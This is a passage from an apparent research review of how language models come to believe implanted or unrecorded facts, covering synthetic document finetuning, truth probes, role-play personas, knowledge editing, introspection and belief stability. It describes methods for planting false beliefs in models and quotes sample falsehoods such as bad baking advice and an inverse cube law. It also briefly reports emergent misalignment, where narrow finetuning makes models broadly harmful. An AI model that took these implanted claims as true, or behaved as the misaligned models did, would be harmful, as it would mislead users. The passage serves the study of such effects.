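Nutter and colleagues also applied truth probes, trained on unrelated facts, to statements that each entity exists. In the unmodified Qwen model, real entities scored 76% on average and made-up ones 45%. After SDF, the scores were 60% and 50%. By both methods, real and made-up entities had become harder to tell apart. When the model answered questions, it treated the unreal entities as real more often than before, whereas on the probe most of the change came from lower scores for real entities.

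One explanation is that SDF made the probe less reliable. A probe fitted to the unmodified Qwen model separated real entities from fiction with an AUROC of 0.84, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 on the models trained with SDF. If training moves the activations in a way the probe wasn't fitted for, scores for real and unreal things could both drift towards the middle. A researcher should therefore report both averages along with the difference between them.

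The unmodified model's probe score for made-up entities, 45%, was close to the dividing line, but when asked directly, the model was almost certain that they weren't real. A middling score for an invented fact, as for a rare truth, doesn't mean that the model is undecided about it.

### Playing a part

A model may also assert fictional claims because it's playing a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether the outputs of truth probes match the character's beliefs or what the model treats as true outside the role. Its main experiments use 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. The most important false statements are those the character would have accepted, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether exists, which Darwin believed.

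The researchers created the personas in several ways. Some models received only a system prompt describing the character, and others were given biographical questions and answers. They also finetuned models on 300 answers in the character's voice. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, trains a model to prefer in-character answers and then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which become harmful in many ways after training on narrow examples such as bad medical advice.

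The probe scores are on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Probe shift" is how far false statements moved towards the true end.

| Training | Probe shift | Defends false claims when challenged | Reasons from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
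| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Finetuning on answers in character made the model identify itself as the character 98.4% of the time but hardly changed the probe's output. The model also usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. Ordinary role-play therefore has little effect on truth probes, though deeper character training shifts their output somewhat. The emergent misalignment row involves different false statements, and its probe shift was measured on claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, so it can't be compared exactly with the other two rows.

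Role-play did have a smaller effect. It lowered probe scores in general, but less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods on the same topics. With a system prompt alone, this difference appeared for all 15 personas. So the character's view affects the probe's scores, but the probe doesn't classify that view as true.

These results apply to fiction only by analogy, because Conan Doyle didn't believe in Holmes the way Darwin's contemporaries believed in the aether. The paper's wider set of personas includes ten fictional ones, such as Gandalf and Sherlock Holmes, and claims such as "The Force binds the galaxy together" are included as beliefs of the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO. But the main figures are based on 15 personas who are all historical. It would be easy to test a model speaking as Dr Watson, which would probably assert that Holmes exists while its probe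 score changed little.

The finding seems to conflict with the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, in which a system prompt was enough to make a truth probe classify false claims as true. Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues used theirs to argue for the false claim as convincingly as possible, while the persona prompts described a character and left the model to work out what that character would believe. The studies also placed the test statement in different parts of the conversation, but in the role-play paper, copying Slocum and colleagues' placement didn't significantly change the results.

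### Implanted facts as hypotheticals

A hypothetical falls between asserting a claim and playing a character, because the writer states a claim to see what would follow from it. Slocum and colleagues found a feature for hypothetical questions behind their adversarial probe. This raises the possibility that a model stores an implanted falsehood partly as a supposition, which it can reason from without accepting. That would fit the behaviour of the model that used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems but rejected the same law when asked to criticise it.

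The evidence for this is thin, since the probe may have been responding partly to the style of the synthetic documents. Known fiction would make a good control. A researcher could train a probe to separate ordinary truths, ordinary falsehoods, explicit hypotheticals and correct statements about stories, then see how it classifies the implanted falsehoods. The hypotheticals and stories would need to contain as many words expressing surprise as the synthetic documents do, or the probe could still sort the statements by style.

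## Real facts that nobody recorded in text

An unrecorded fact is a true statement about the real world that no training text contains, whatever its date. For example, the number of paper clips in a desk drawer is usually missing from the training text, but someone can open the drawer and count them. Orrenite is missing because no such mineral exists. A true post-cutoff fact also meets the definition for an older model, but it usually enters the next model's training text through news reports, while most unrecorded facts never reach any model.

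| Type | Made-up example | What the training text offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Private detail | A retired teacher in Leeds ate toast for breakfast on 3 March 2019 | What people usually eat |
| Unpublished measurement | An oak in a private garden is 14.2 metres tall | How tall oaks usually grow |
| Undigitised ledger | A grocer sold 31 pounds of sugar on one day in 1887 | What grocers sold at the time |
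| Die roll | A die rolled for the experiment landed on four | Each face comes up a sixth of the time |
| Property of the model itself | The model would continue "1, 4, 6" with an even number | Little or nothing about this particular model |

### What a model can infer anyway

Some statements that nobody has written down are still easy to get right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) separates systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary ones, which don't. Perhaps no text states that 572 is less than 120,523, but a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that it's true. No rule determines whether a particular person ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. But if someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, that fact can be systematic too, and a model that has read about the habit can infer a lunch that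 nobody mentioned.

Most unrecorded facts can be predicted only in part, unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, which can be worked out exactly. A model can't determine what a particular teacher in Leeds ate, for example, but toast is a much better guess than lobster.

Kalai and Vempala also use an estimate of how much is missing from the training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text is close to the chance that the next fact someone writes down will be new. If half of all posts about lunch report a meal that no other post mentions, then about half of future posts will report a meal that the text doesn't contain. The estimate covers only facts that people eventually write down, so it excludes most facts about paper clips.

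For arbitrary facts, sorting true statements from false ones is hopeless, and so is producing true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the two with an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

The error rate is the share of a model's statements that are false. The sorting error is how often the model's probabilities misclassify statements from a set that is half true and half false. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If the training text doesn't reveal people's birthdays, the model can only sort true birthdays from false ones by chance, so its sorting error is about 0.5. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the error rate, ignoring answers such as "I don't know", is at least 1 − 1/364 − δ, or about 99.7% if δ is close to zero. When the researchers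 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

### The independence argument

These results suggest more generally that the truth of an unrecorded fact can't by itself affect what an unedited model believes. The argument for this has two premises.

1. A model's answer depends only on its training, its prompt and chance. If D is the training data, Q the prompt and ε everything random, such as the model's starting weights and the sampling of words, then the answer is A = f(D, Q, ε).
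2. Let T be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it's false, and let R stand for the regularities in the training text that bear on it. For someone who already knows R, learning T reveals nothing more about the training, the prompt or chance. In symbols, (D, Q, ε) ⊥ T | R, where ⊥ means "is independent of".

Anything calculated from quantities that are independent of T is also independent of T. For every possible answer a, therefore:

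P(A = a | T = 1, R) = P(A = a | T = 0, R)

The model is just as likely to give a particular answer if the statement is true as if it is false. The same goes for the probability it states and for a truth probe's score, as long as the probe's training labels don't reveal the fact.

The closest published idea to this argument is an assumption in Kalai and Vempala's proof. They call facts regular if, given the training text, every claim that the text doesn't contain is equally likely to be true. This condition is stronger than independence, because it gives the model no reason to think the teacher ate toast rather than lobster. The independence argument allows the model to consider toast more likely, and only rules out any further effect of what the teacher really ate.

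#### A die roll

Suppose a researcher rolls a fair die in a closed room and asks a model which face came up. The model has a habit of saying "four", which it does 40% of the time, and it says each other number 12% of the time. It says "four" 40% of the time when the die shows four and also when the die shows two. Its chance of being right is

(1/6) × 0.40 + 5 × (1/6) × 0.12 = 1/6

so the habit neither helps nor hurts.

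Now suppose the die is loaded. It lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, and the training text contains the manufacturer's report of these odds. The model gives "The die landed on six" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five statements 0.1. Over many rolls, the true statement gets an average probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.30. The five false ones share the remaining 0.70, an average of 0.14 each. A researcher who compared these averages would find that the model believes true unrecorded facts about twice as strongly as false ones. But the model gives "The die landed on six" 0.5 whether or not it did, so the whole difference comes from the published report.

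### Where the premises can fail

The premise about what an answer depends on is hard to dispute if "prompt" covers everything the model receives, including search results and camera readings. The assumption of independence is easier to dispute.

Some of the difficulty comes from regularities that a researcher doesn't know about. The grocer's sugar sales in 1887 may be connected to a shipping strike, a poor harvest or a local festival that newspapers reported. The argument still holds if R includes these connections, but R may then nearly determine the answer, leaving the fact only technically unrecorded. A die roll is the cleanest example because it has no such connections.

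The fact may also leak. A local historian might quote the ledger on a website, or a researcher who knows the answer might phrase the question in a way that favours it. Rolling the die after writing the questions prevents biased phrasing. Leaks into training data are harder to prevent, because once a researcher publishes a list of unrecorded facts, later models may be trained on it.

#### Clues in the wording

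Even without a leak, a model can infer a fact from the answer options. The effect was large in the FictionalQA experiments, where Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents covering two thirds of their made-up events, then gave it four-option questions about all of them. Guessing would score 25%.

| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
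| Events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by 13.4 points on events described in its training documents and by 12.9 points on events that weren't, so most of the improvement can't come from learning the particular facts. The researchers conclude that the model mainly learned general patterns in the documents.

Poor answer options made this easier. One question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only the last is a person. "Western and Eastern" was an option in about a third of all questions. The model newly got 183 questions about left-out events right, and in 54 of those it had picked "Western and Eastern" before training.

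If the questions had been about real but unrecorded events, a score of 43.4% would have looked like knowledge the model couldn't have. Drawing the right and wrong options at random from the same list, as a die does, removes the clue to which option is right.

#### Facts that someone thought worth mentioning

If a researcher asks people for unrecorded facts about their homes, they will mention unusual things, such as a piano in the kitchen, and leave out ordinary ones, such as a kettle. The true statements will then be less plausible than their false versions, so a model will tend to prefer the false ones, even though truth itself has no effect. Slocum and colleagues met the same problem with news events. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the statement first and then finding out whether it's true, for example by asking whether there is a piano in kitchens picked at random.

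### Facts about the model itself

No training text records whether a new model would continue "1, 4, 6" with an even number. But that fact and the model's answer to a question about it both result from the model's training, so they aren't independent and the argument doesn't apply. The argument does apply to a fact such as which machine in a data centre is running the model, because the model's calculations don't ordinarily depend on that.

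The argument leaves open that a model could know such things, but whether models do is a question about introspection. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, count a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model doesn't, even when given the first model's training data. They asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as the second character of a reply or whether a number they would give is even. Without finetuning, models did no better than always naming the most common answer. Finetuning GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

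Each model also predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same examples did. Llama 70B beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama by 17 points. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further finetuning, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. This is fairly good evidence of access to unrecorded facts, though the second model saw only samples of the first one's behaviour, and the definition requires it to see the first one's full training data. The ability was narrow, failing for longer outputs such as stories. The model may simply work out its reply internally and then report the property it was asked about.

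Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested randomly chosen facts. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of the same kind, such as two flats or two refrigerators. They assigned each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options, such as ceiling height. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating the weights, and then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

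The finetuned models' reported weights correlated with the weights that guided their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations for the original models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, were 0.10 and −0.01. Training on correct reports about other characters raised the finetuned models' correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

Nobody wrote these weights down in the training data, but they are unrecorded in a weaker sense than a die roll, because a statistician could estimate them from the 50 choices. The models may therefore have inferred the weights from text instead of inspecting themselves, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. A stricter test would use only the difference between each learned weight and the intended one, since that difference can't be estimated from the choices in the training data.

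Other results are negative. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and compared their answers with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

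Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some apparent successes at introspection came from clues in the input. In one earlier study, models had to predict how strongly they held a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, against a claim in the prompt that the capital is Rome. The models' accuracy on this three-way task was between 0.42 and 0.54, while simple classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored between 0.48 and 0.57. So a model could score this well without using information about its own beliefs.

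Clues in the input are easier to rule out when researchers change the model's activations directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injects a pattern that represents a concept and asks whether the model notices anything. The prompt doesn't reveal whether there was an injection, and no training text could. Claude models noticed some of the injections. Singh and colleagues then added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection there too, so they may have detected that something was unusual without recognising what it was. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model from the original study.

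Facts about the model are therefore an exception to the independence argument, but the best evidence covers simple properties and models that researchers trained for the task. Facts about the model make poor test facts for studying the effect of truth on belief.

### Does truth matter after editing?

The argument needs to be checked again for edited models, because an edit adds text about the fact. Suppose researchers use SDF to teach one model that the die landed on four and another that it landed on two. If they write both sets of documents from the same template, nothing that goes into either model depends on the real roll, apart from the number itself. The true belief should therefore be exactly as deep as the false one, on average over many rolls.

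The ledger is different because a true entry fits with other facts. If the documents quote the whole page, the day's sales add up to the grocer's total. Changing 31 pounds of sugar to 47 makes the sum wrong unless the researchers also change the total, and then perhaps the week's total and the supplier's bill. The entry may also be connected to facts in the training text that the researchers haven't noticed. Only a false entry can contradict an accurate record. So truth could affect how well an edit works, but only through regularities that connect the fact to the rest of the record.

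A careful enough forger could remove this advantage. If models favour regularity rather than truth, as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* suggests, a model should find a fully rewritten ledger as believable as the original. Sutradhar and Roger's results are consistent with this, since their trained model registered true and false tagged facts almost identically, but all of their facts were recorded.

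Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Knowingly Wrong*. They took 20 facts from Wikipedia's current events page and kept the 12 for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true version. For each fact, they finetuned one copy of the model on questions and answers that assumed the truth and another on a matched set that assumed a falsehood. They then measured how often the finetuned models gave harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions.

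Models trained on the true versions stayed at the normal rate, while models trained on the false ones generally got worse. The size of the decline correlated with how far a truth probe still scored the true version above the false one after training (0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). The side effects were smaller for 11 of the 12 facts when the training answers came from a description of a world in which the falsehood was true, rather than from an instruction to assert it.

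Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts its knowledge from a falsehood. That is plausible, and it would mean that training a model on the true result of a die roll has the same side effects as training it on a false one. But their experiment can't confirm this, because the model already favoured the truth about all 12 facts, so every false version was also one it disbelieved. Separating the effects of falsehood and disbelief would take true statements that the model disbelieves, or unrecorded facts for which it favours no answer.

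### Invented facts as stand-ins

Researchers who want facts that can't be in a model's training data usually make them up, because this is easy and lets them control exactly what text the model is given. Three collections of made-up facts come closest to real facts that nobody recorded.

FictionalQA contains 15 documents on each of 100 events, in styles such as news reports and blog posts. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested events "that could have maybe happened but never did". Removing duplicates and guessable questions left 3,036 of the original 7,500 questions. The design lets researchers control which events a model reads about and in what style.

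Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors for *TOFU*, with 20 questions and answers about each, to study unlearning, which means removing the effect of some training data from a model. Since these authors don't exist, researchers can train a second model without the data on some of them and check whether the first model behaves the same way after unlearning that data.

In a first draft of 50 fictional authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980, very often 1975, and often used words such as "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. A model with the same biases could have guessed many answers. The researchers therefore chose details such as birthplace, birth year and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

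TOFU has also been public since January 2024. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still states that TOFU's contents can't appear in pretraining data. This was true of models from 2023, but someone would have to check whether it is true of a newer model.

The stand-in most like a die roll comes from Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*. A data watermark is a marker that the owner of a text hides in it, to show later that a model trained on it. Theirs are facts about invented things, such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina". A language model lists plausible countries, and the researchers pick one at random. To test a model, they compare how well it predicts the watermark with how well it predicts 1,000 versions with other randomly chosen details:

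z = (loss on the watermark − average loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

A lower loss means a better prediction, and a z below about −1.7 counts as evidence that the model trained on the watermark. Small models trained on 100 million tokens reached this threshold only with 256 or more watermark documents. Because the country is picked at random, a model that never saw the documents should have an average z of about zero across many picks. A single pick is less reliable, because a model might associate pies with Argentina anyway.

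| Stand-in | What it controls | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| FictionalQA | Which events a model reads about, and in what style | Clues in the answer options, and patterns shared between events |
| TOFU | Which authors a model has seen | Habits of the model that wrote the answers, and leaks since 2024 |
| Watermarks | Which answer is "right", by random choice | Whether the model treats the subject as real |

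None of these contains an unrecorded truth. TOFU's truth ratio compares the average probability of several wrong answers with the probability of a reworded right answer. But an answer counts as right only because it matches the researchers' file, so if they had written a different birth year, that year would be right instead. Facts about the oak in the garden don't depend on what a file says, so editing the file would only make the file wrong.

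A model may also refuse to answer questions about an invented subject because the name wasn't in its training data, whereas that data includes a great deal about real subjects such as oaks and the city of Leeds. And because Heritage Pie is invented, no shipping record or supplier's bill could contradict the claim that it comes from Argentina. It therefore can't be used to test whether a true claim is easier to implant because it fits with other facts.

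### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared true and false unrecorded facts, either before or after editing. Slocum and colleagues implanted both true and false facts, but used the true ones as controls for a probe. The claim that truth makes no difference to a model's belief in facts such as die rolls therefore rests on the independence argument, not on measurements.

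The comparison would take little effort to run on an unedited model, and it would be useful even if it found nothing. Suppose a researcher flips a coin 1,000 times, numbers the flips, and has a truth probe classify a statement about each one, such as "Flip 1 landed heads". If the results haven't leaked, the probe's accuracy should fall between about 47% and 53% in 95% of such experiments, regardless of the model's biases. An accuracy of 60% would be strong evidence of a leak or a mistake in the setup, and the same fault might be inflating the probe's scores on ordinary facts.

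## Whether the kinds still differ once prior belief is held equal

Inverse cube gravity may be hard to implant only because models assign it a very low prior probability, and many false events from after the cutoff may be easy to implant only because models assign them a fairly high one. If so, the kinds of test fact are just a proxy for the model's prior belief, and researchers could sort a test set by prior belief alone.

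Several studies come close to assuming this. Slocum and colleagues describe their four categories as grouped by prior plausibility, and Sutradhar and Roger sort theirs by the strength of the model's prior. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) applies the same idea to statements in a prompt. Models without finetuning were right 60% to 75% of the time when the prompt added new information, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The paper suggests that new information is a weaker case of contradiction. For example, if a prompt states that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, the training data probably contains nothing that contradicts it, but the model still has a weak prior against such an effect.

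### The argument for a single number

Each change that finetuning makes to the weights depends on the current weights and the new text, so the original training text can affect the result only through what the model has already learned. If the editing documents are otherwise alike, whether a claim is fictional or recent can matter only if the model's weights reflect this in some way.

The rival view is that a single probability, the model's prior belief p, captures everything relevant that the model has learned about a claim. If Y is the result of an edit and K is the kind of fact, this view implies that Y ⊥ K | p. Once p is known, learning K wouldn't help to predict Y.

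| Method | What the view predicts for two facts with equal priors |
|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | The edit works equally well for a contradicted falsehood and a new truth |
| Truth probes | An unedited model's activations give both facts the same score, on average |
| SDF | Both facts reach the same belief depth after the same number of documents |

The rival view allows truth and corpus presence to shape the prior, and denies only that truth has any further effect once the prior is known. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a model with 86 million parameters preferred correct answers to equally frequent random errors 59.0% of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. In the larger model, correct answers therefore had a higher prior than errors of the same frequency.

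### Evidence that prior belief predicts the result

The most relevant evidence is in an appendix by Slocum and colleagues, who estimated the model's prior belief in each of their 24 false claims in two ways. They asked the unedited model to rate each claim from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), with 5 meaning false but conceivable. They also used the normalised probability of the false option in multiple-choice questions. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict belief scores after SDF from each measure.

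The model's own ratings predicted success weakly. The option probabilities predicted it much better, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims in most of the tests (r² near 0.6). Comparing option probabilities is therefore a better way to estimate a prior than asking the model how plausible a claim sounds.

This result fits the rival view but can't establish it. The researchers chose the categories to differ in plausibility, so a curve based on the prior partly reflects the differences between categories. They didn't report whether the category still helped predict success once the formula included the prior, or whether the prior predicted success within a single category. With five claims in each of three categories and nine in the other, neither test would have been very informative.

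Editing methods that change one fact at a time show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) tested four methods on three older models, using 2,000 CounterFact edits for each model. They defined an edit's perplexingness as −log p, where p is the probability of the new answer before the edit, and measured failure by the same formula after the edit. Perplexingness and failure were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model and method, but the correlation ranged from 0.64 for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large (41% of the variation explained) to 0.06 for ROME on GPT-J (less than 1%). One possible reason for the low correlations is that an editor that makes nearly every new answer probable leaves little variation in failure to explain.

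Ge and colleagues also found no significant link between the probability of the old answer and the success of the edit. This counts somewhat against the idea that contradiction itself makes edits hard, since a more probable old answer should then make an edit harder. But every CounterFact edit contradicts an old answer, so the test only compares more probable old answers with less probable ones and includes no edits without an old answer.

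#### Surprise and side effects

Prior probability also predicts how much training on a new text affects a model's unrelated answers. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts of eleven kinds, ranging from simple true facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. Each text contained one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion" or "electrician". They trained a model on one text at a time by inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data.

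After a model read that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, it sometimes described sand or polluted water as vermilion too. The researchers call this priming and score it as

S = average over test prompts of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

If training raised the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand typically is" from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt would contribute 100 to the average.

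The best predictor of priming was how probable the keyword had been in its own text before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little occurred above that. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it. It also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword. These texts have the same starting probabilities in the test prompts, so the result doesn't simply come from dividing by smaller numbers for rarer words.

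Sun and colleagues then tested whether surprise causes the spread. They took the 48 texts that primed most and added sentences that led up to the keyword gradually, which made it less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, though the models still learned the original text. Ordinary paraphrases reduced priming less, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

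This is the broadest comparison of kinds within one experiment, and a single number predicted the outcome well across all of them. But that number was the probability of a word rather than belief in a claim, and the outcome was priming, a side effect, rather than depth of belief. The mechanism also seems to differ between models. Priming rose with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

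### Training models on three false facts

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a blog post, asks directly whether a belief's prior determines how much it resists change. The study used SDF on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, training a separate copy on each of three claims that Wang and colleagues had classed as egregiously false:

- Cakes need frozen butter in the batter, among other bad baking advice (40,000 documents).
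- Astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024 (60,000 documents).
- The results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is (80,000 documents).

For each claim, a language model wrote 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated control statements. For example, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 would make it more likely that schools updated their science lessons in 2025. One control statement was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins.

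The probabilities come from difference-of-means truth probes on the models' middle layers. The author trained the probes on Spanish vocabulary statements because a probe trained on these averaged 93.5% accuracy on other subjects in the 8B model. The table shows the average score before SDF and the change after it.

| Claim | Statements | 3B before | 3B change | 8B before | 8B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
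| Baking | The claim | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.09 | +0.38 |
| | Consequences | 0.48 | +0.27 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| | Negations | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | The claim | 0.94 | +0.05 | 0.85 | +0.09 |
| | Consequences | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| | Negations | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | The claim | 0.68 | +0.21 | 0.40 | +0.54 |
| | Consequences | 0.64 | +0.10 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
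| | Negations | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

In the 3B model, belief in the consequences rose for all three claims, but the control beliefs changed too. The control beliefs changed less in the 8B model, and belief in the consequences clearly rose only for the mathematics claim. So the larger model's changes were more specific, but they left the new belief poorly connected to related beliefs.

#### Did extreme beliefs resist?

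Neighbouring beliefs changed even when the prior was strong. Consequences that started low tended to rise the most, and negations that started high tended to fall the most. The rank correlation between starting score and change averaged −0.67 for consequences and −0.39 for negations.

Random error could produce some of this pattern. If a probe happens to score a statement too low before training, its next score will probably be higher even if the model's belief hasn't changed. The control statements showed no such trend, which suggests that error doesn't explain the whole pattern. But a separate set of plainly true statements, also unrelated to the claims, drifted towards the middle. Their average score in the 8B model fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83.

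The results look different when we compare the three claims' final belief scores instead of how far they moved. In the 3B model, the baking claim finished at 0.80, the mathematics claim at 0.89 and the dwarf planet claim at 0.99, the same order they started in. In the 8B model, the baking claim again started lowest and finished lowest, at 0.47, while the other two both reached 0.94. An unlikely claim can therefore move further than a likely one and still end up less believed. This may be why the post concludes that extreme beliefs aren't resistant, while Slocum and colleagues, who scored beliefs after training, found implausible claims harder to implant.

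A claim's category can also be a loose guide to the model's prior belief. All three claims were classed as egregious, yet their starting scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.94. The discovery of a dwarf planet is fairly plausible, so its high score makes sense. Taken at face value, the 3B model's score for another claim means it believed that mathematics probably depends on location, which is harder to accept. More likely, a probe trained on Spanish vocabulary doesn't measure plausibility well for such an odd claim.

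#### Damage to the probe's general accuracy

Before training, the 8B model's average score was 0.88 higher for plain truths than for plain falsehoods. SDF reduced this gap to 0.78 for the baking claim, 0.73 for the dwarf planet and 0.67 for mathematics. The 3B model's gap fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. Refitting the probe after training didn't remove the effect.

The study also trained the 8B model on three other datasets. Travel-booking dialogues and assistant conversations left the gap at 0.88 and 0.89, but mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, a larger drop than the false baking documents caused. Falsehood is therefore not the only possible cause. In the 8B model, the damage also grew as the number of false documents rose from 40,000 to 80,000. A control with an equal number of synthetic documents about true claims would help separate the effect of falsehood from those of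 style and quantity.

### Equal probability, different stability

The clearest evidence that prior belief is incomplete comes from the measure of fragility that Dies and colleagues illustrated with Paris and Oslo. They call it graded belief stability:

γ(P) = |{x in X, x ≠ P : Pr(P | x) > t}| / |{x in X, x ≠ P}|

P is the belief, and X contains every statement that the model doesn't reject, including those on which it suspends judgement. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P supposing x is true, and bars around a set denote the number of statements in it. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as true.

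Suppose that X contains five statements, t is 0.5, and the model gives both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.9. These conditional probabilities are made up:

| Supposed statement | Paris is in France | Oslo is in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.90 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.90 | – |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Surat is in India | 0.91 | 0.90 |
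| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The Paris belief stays above 0.5 in all four cases, so γ = 1. The Oslo belief does so in only three, so γ = 0.75, although the two beliefs have the same prior. To estimate the real conditional probabilities, the researchers wrote sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained a three-way probe on the model's activations for them.

Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a flexible curve fitted to belief probability explained less than half of the variation in stability on statements left out of the fitting. The median R² was 0.46 for statements about cities, 0.39 for medicine and 0.47 for word definitions. The remaining variation wasn't just noise, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile in different models. This variation was positively correlated in 99.0% of model pairs, with median correlations between 0.23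 and 0.31. Some of the agreement could come from the measurement, though, since all the models were tested with the same statements and the same type of probe.

#### Challenges to matched beliefs

The researchers challenged the models three times about each belief in a pair matched on probability. They expressed doubt, with questions such as "Are you sure about that?", but offered no evidence. They measured movement as the average size of the change in the model's support for its first answer after each challenge. If support goes from 0.9 to 0.7, then to 0.8 and then to 0.6, the movement is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.17.

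The less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations (83.3%), but the differences were small, with medians from 0.011 to 0.026. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. The measure also counts movement towards the original answer, so it reflects how unsteady a belief is more than how far it shifts away from that answer.

A defender of the rival view could reasonably reply that stability might be a better measurement of the same underlying confidence, because the probe estimates the prior with some error while stability combines many estimates about the same belief. In a matched pair, the less stable belief could be the one whose prior the probe overestimated.

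Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, held prior belief equal in another way, by selecting 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They also asked about related facts and multiplied the model's accuracy on the main question by the geometric average of its accuracy on the related ones.

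Across four models, they compared the questions with the highest and lowest scores on this measure, again using only questions that each model always got right. Each group contained 35% of the questions. In one set of tests, misleading peers lowered accuracy by 11.3 to 18.7 points in the high group and 22.6 to 28.8 points in the low group. But a model can still be more confident on some of these questions than on others, because a model that gives the right answer 98% of the time has about a 55% chance of getting 30 out of 30.

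These studies show that a single probability, at least as researchers now measure it, leaves out something that affects how beliefs respond to pressure. They don't show that the kind of test fact explains what is left out, because Dies and colleagues didn't compare different kinds of fact at equal prior belief, and Xu and colleagues used only recorded truths.

#### Two hints that the kinds matter

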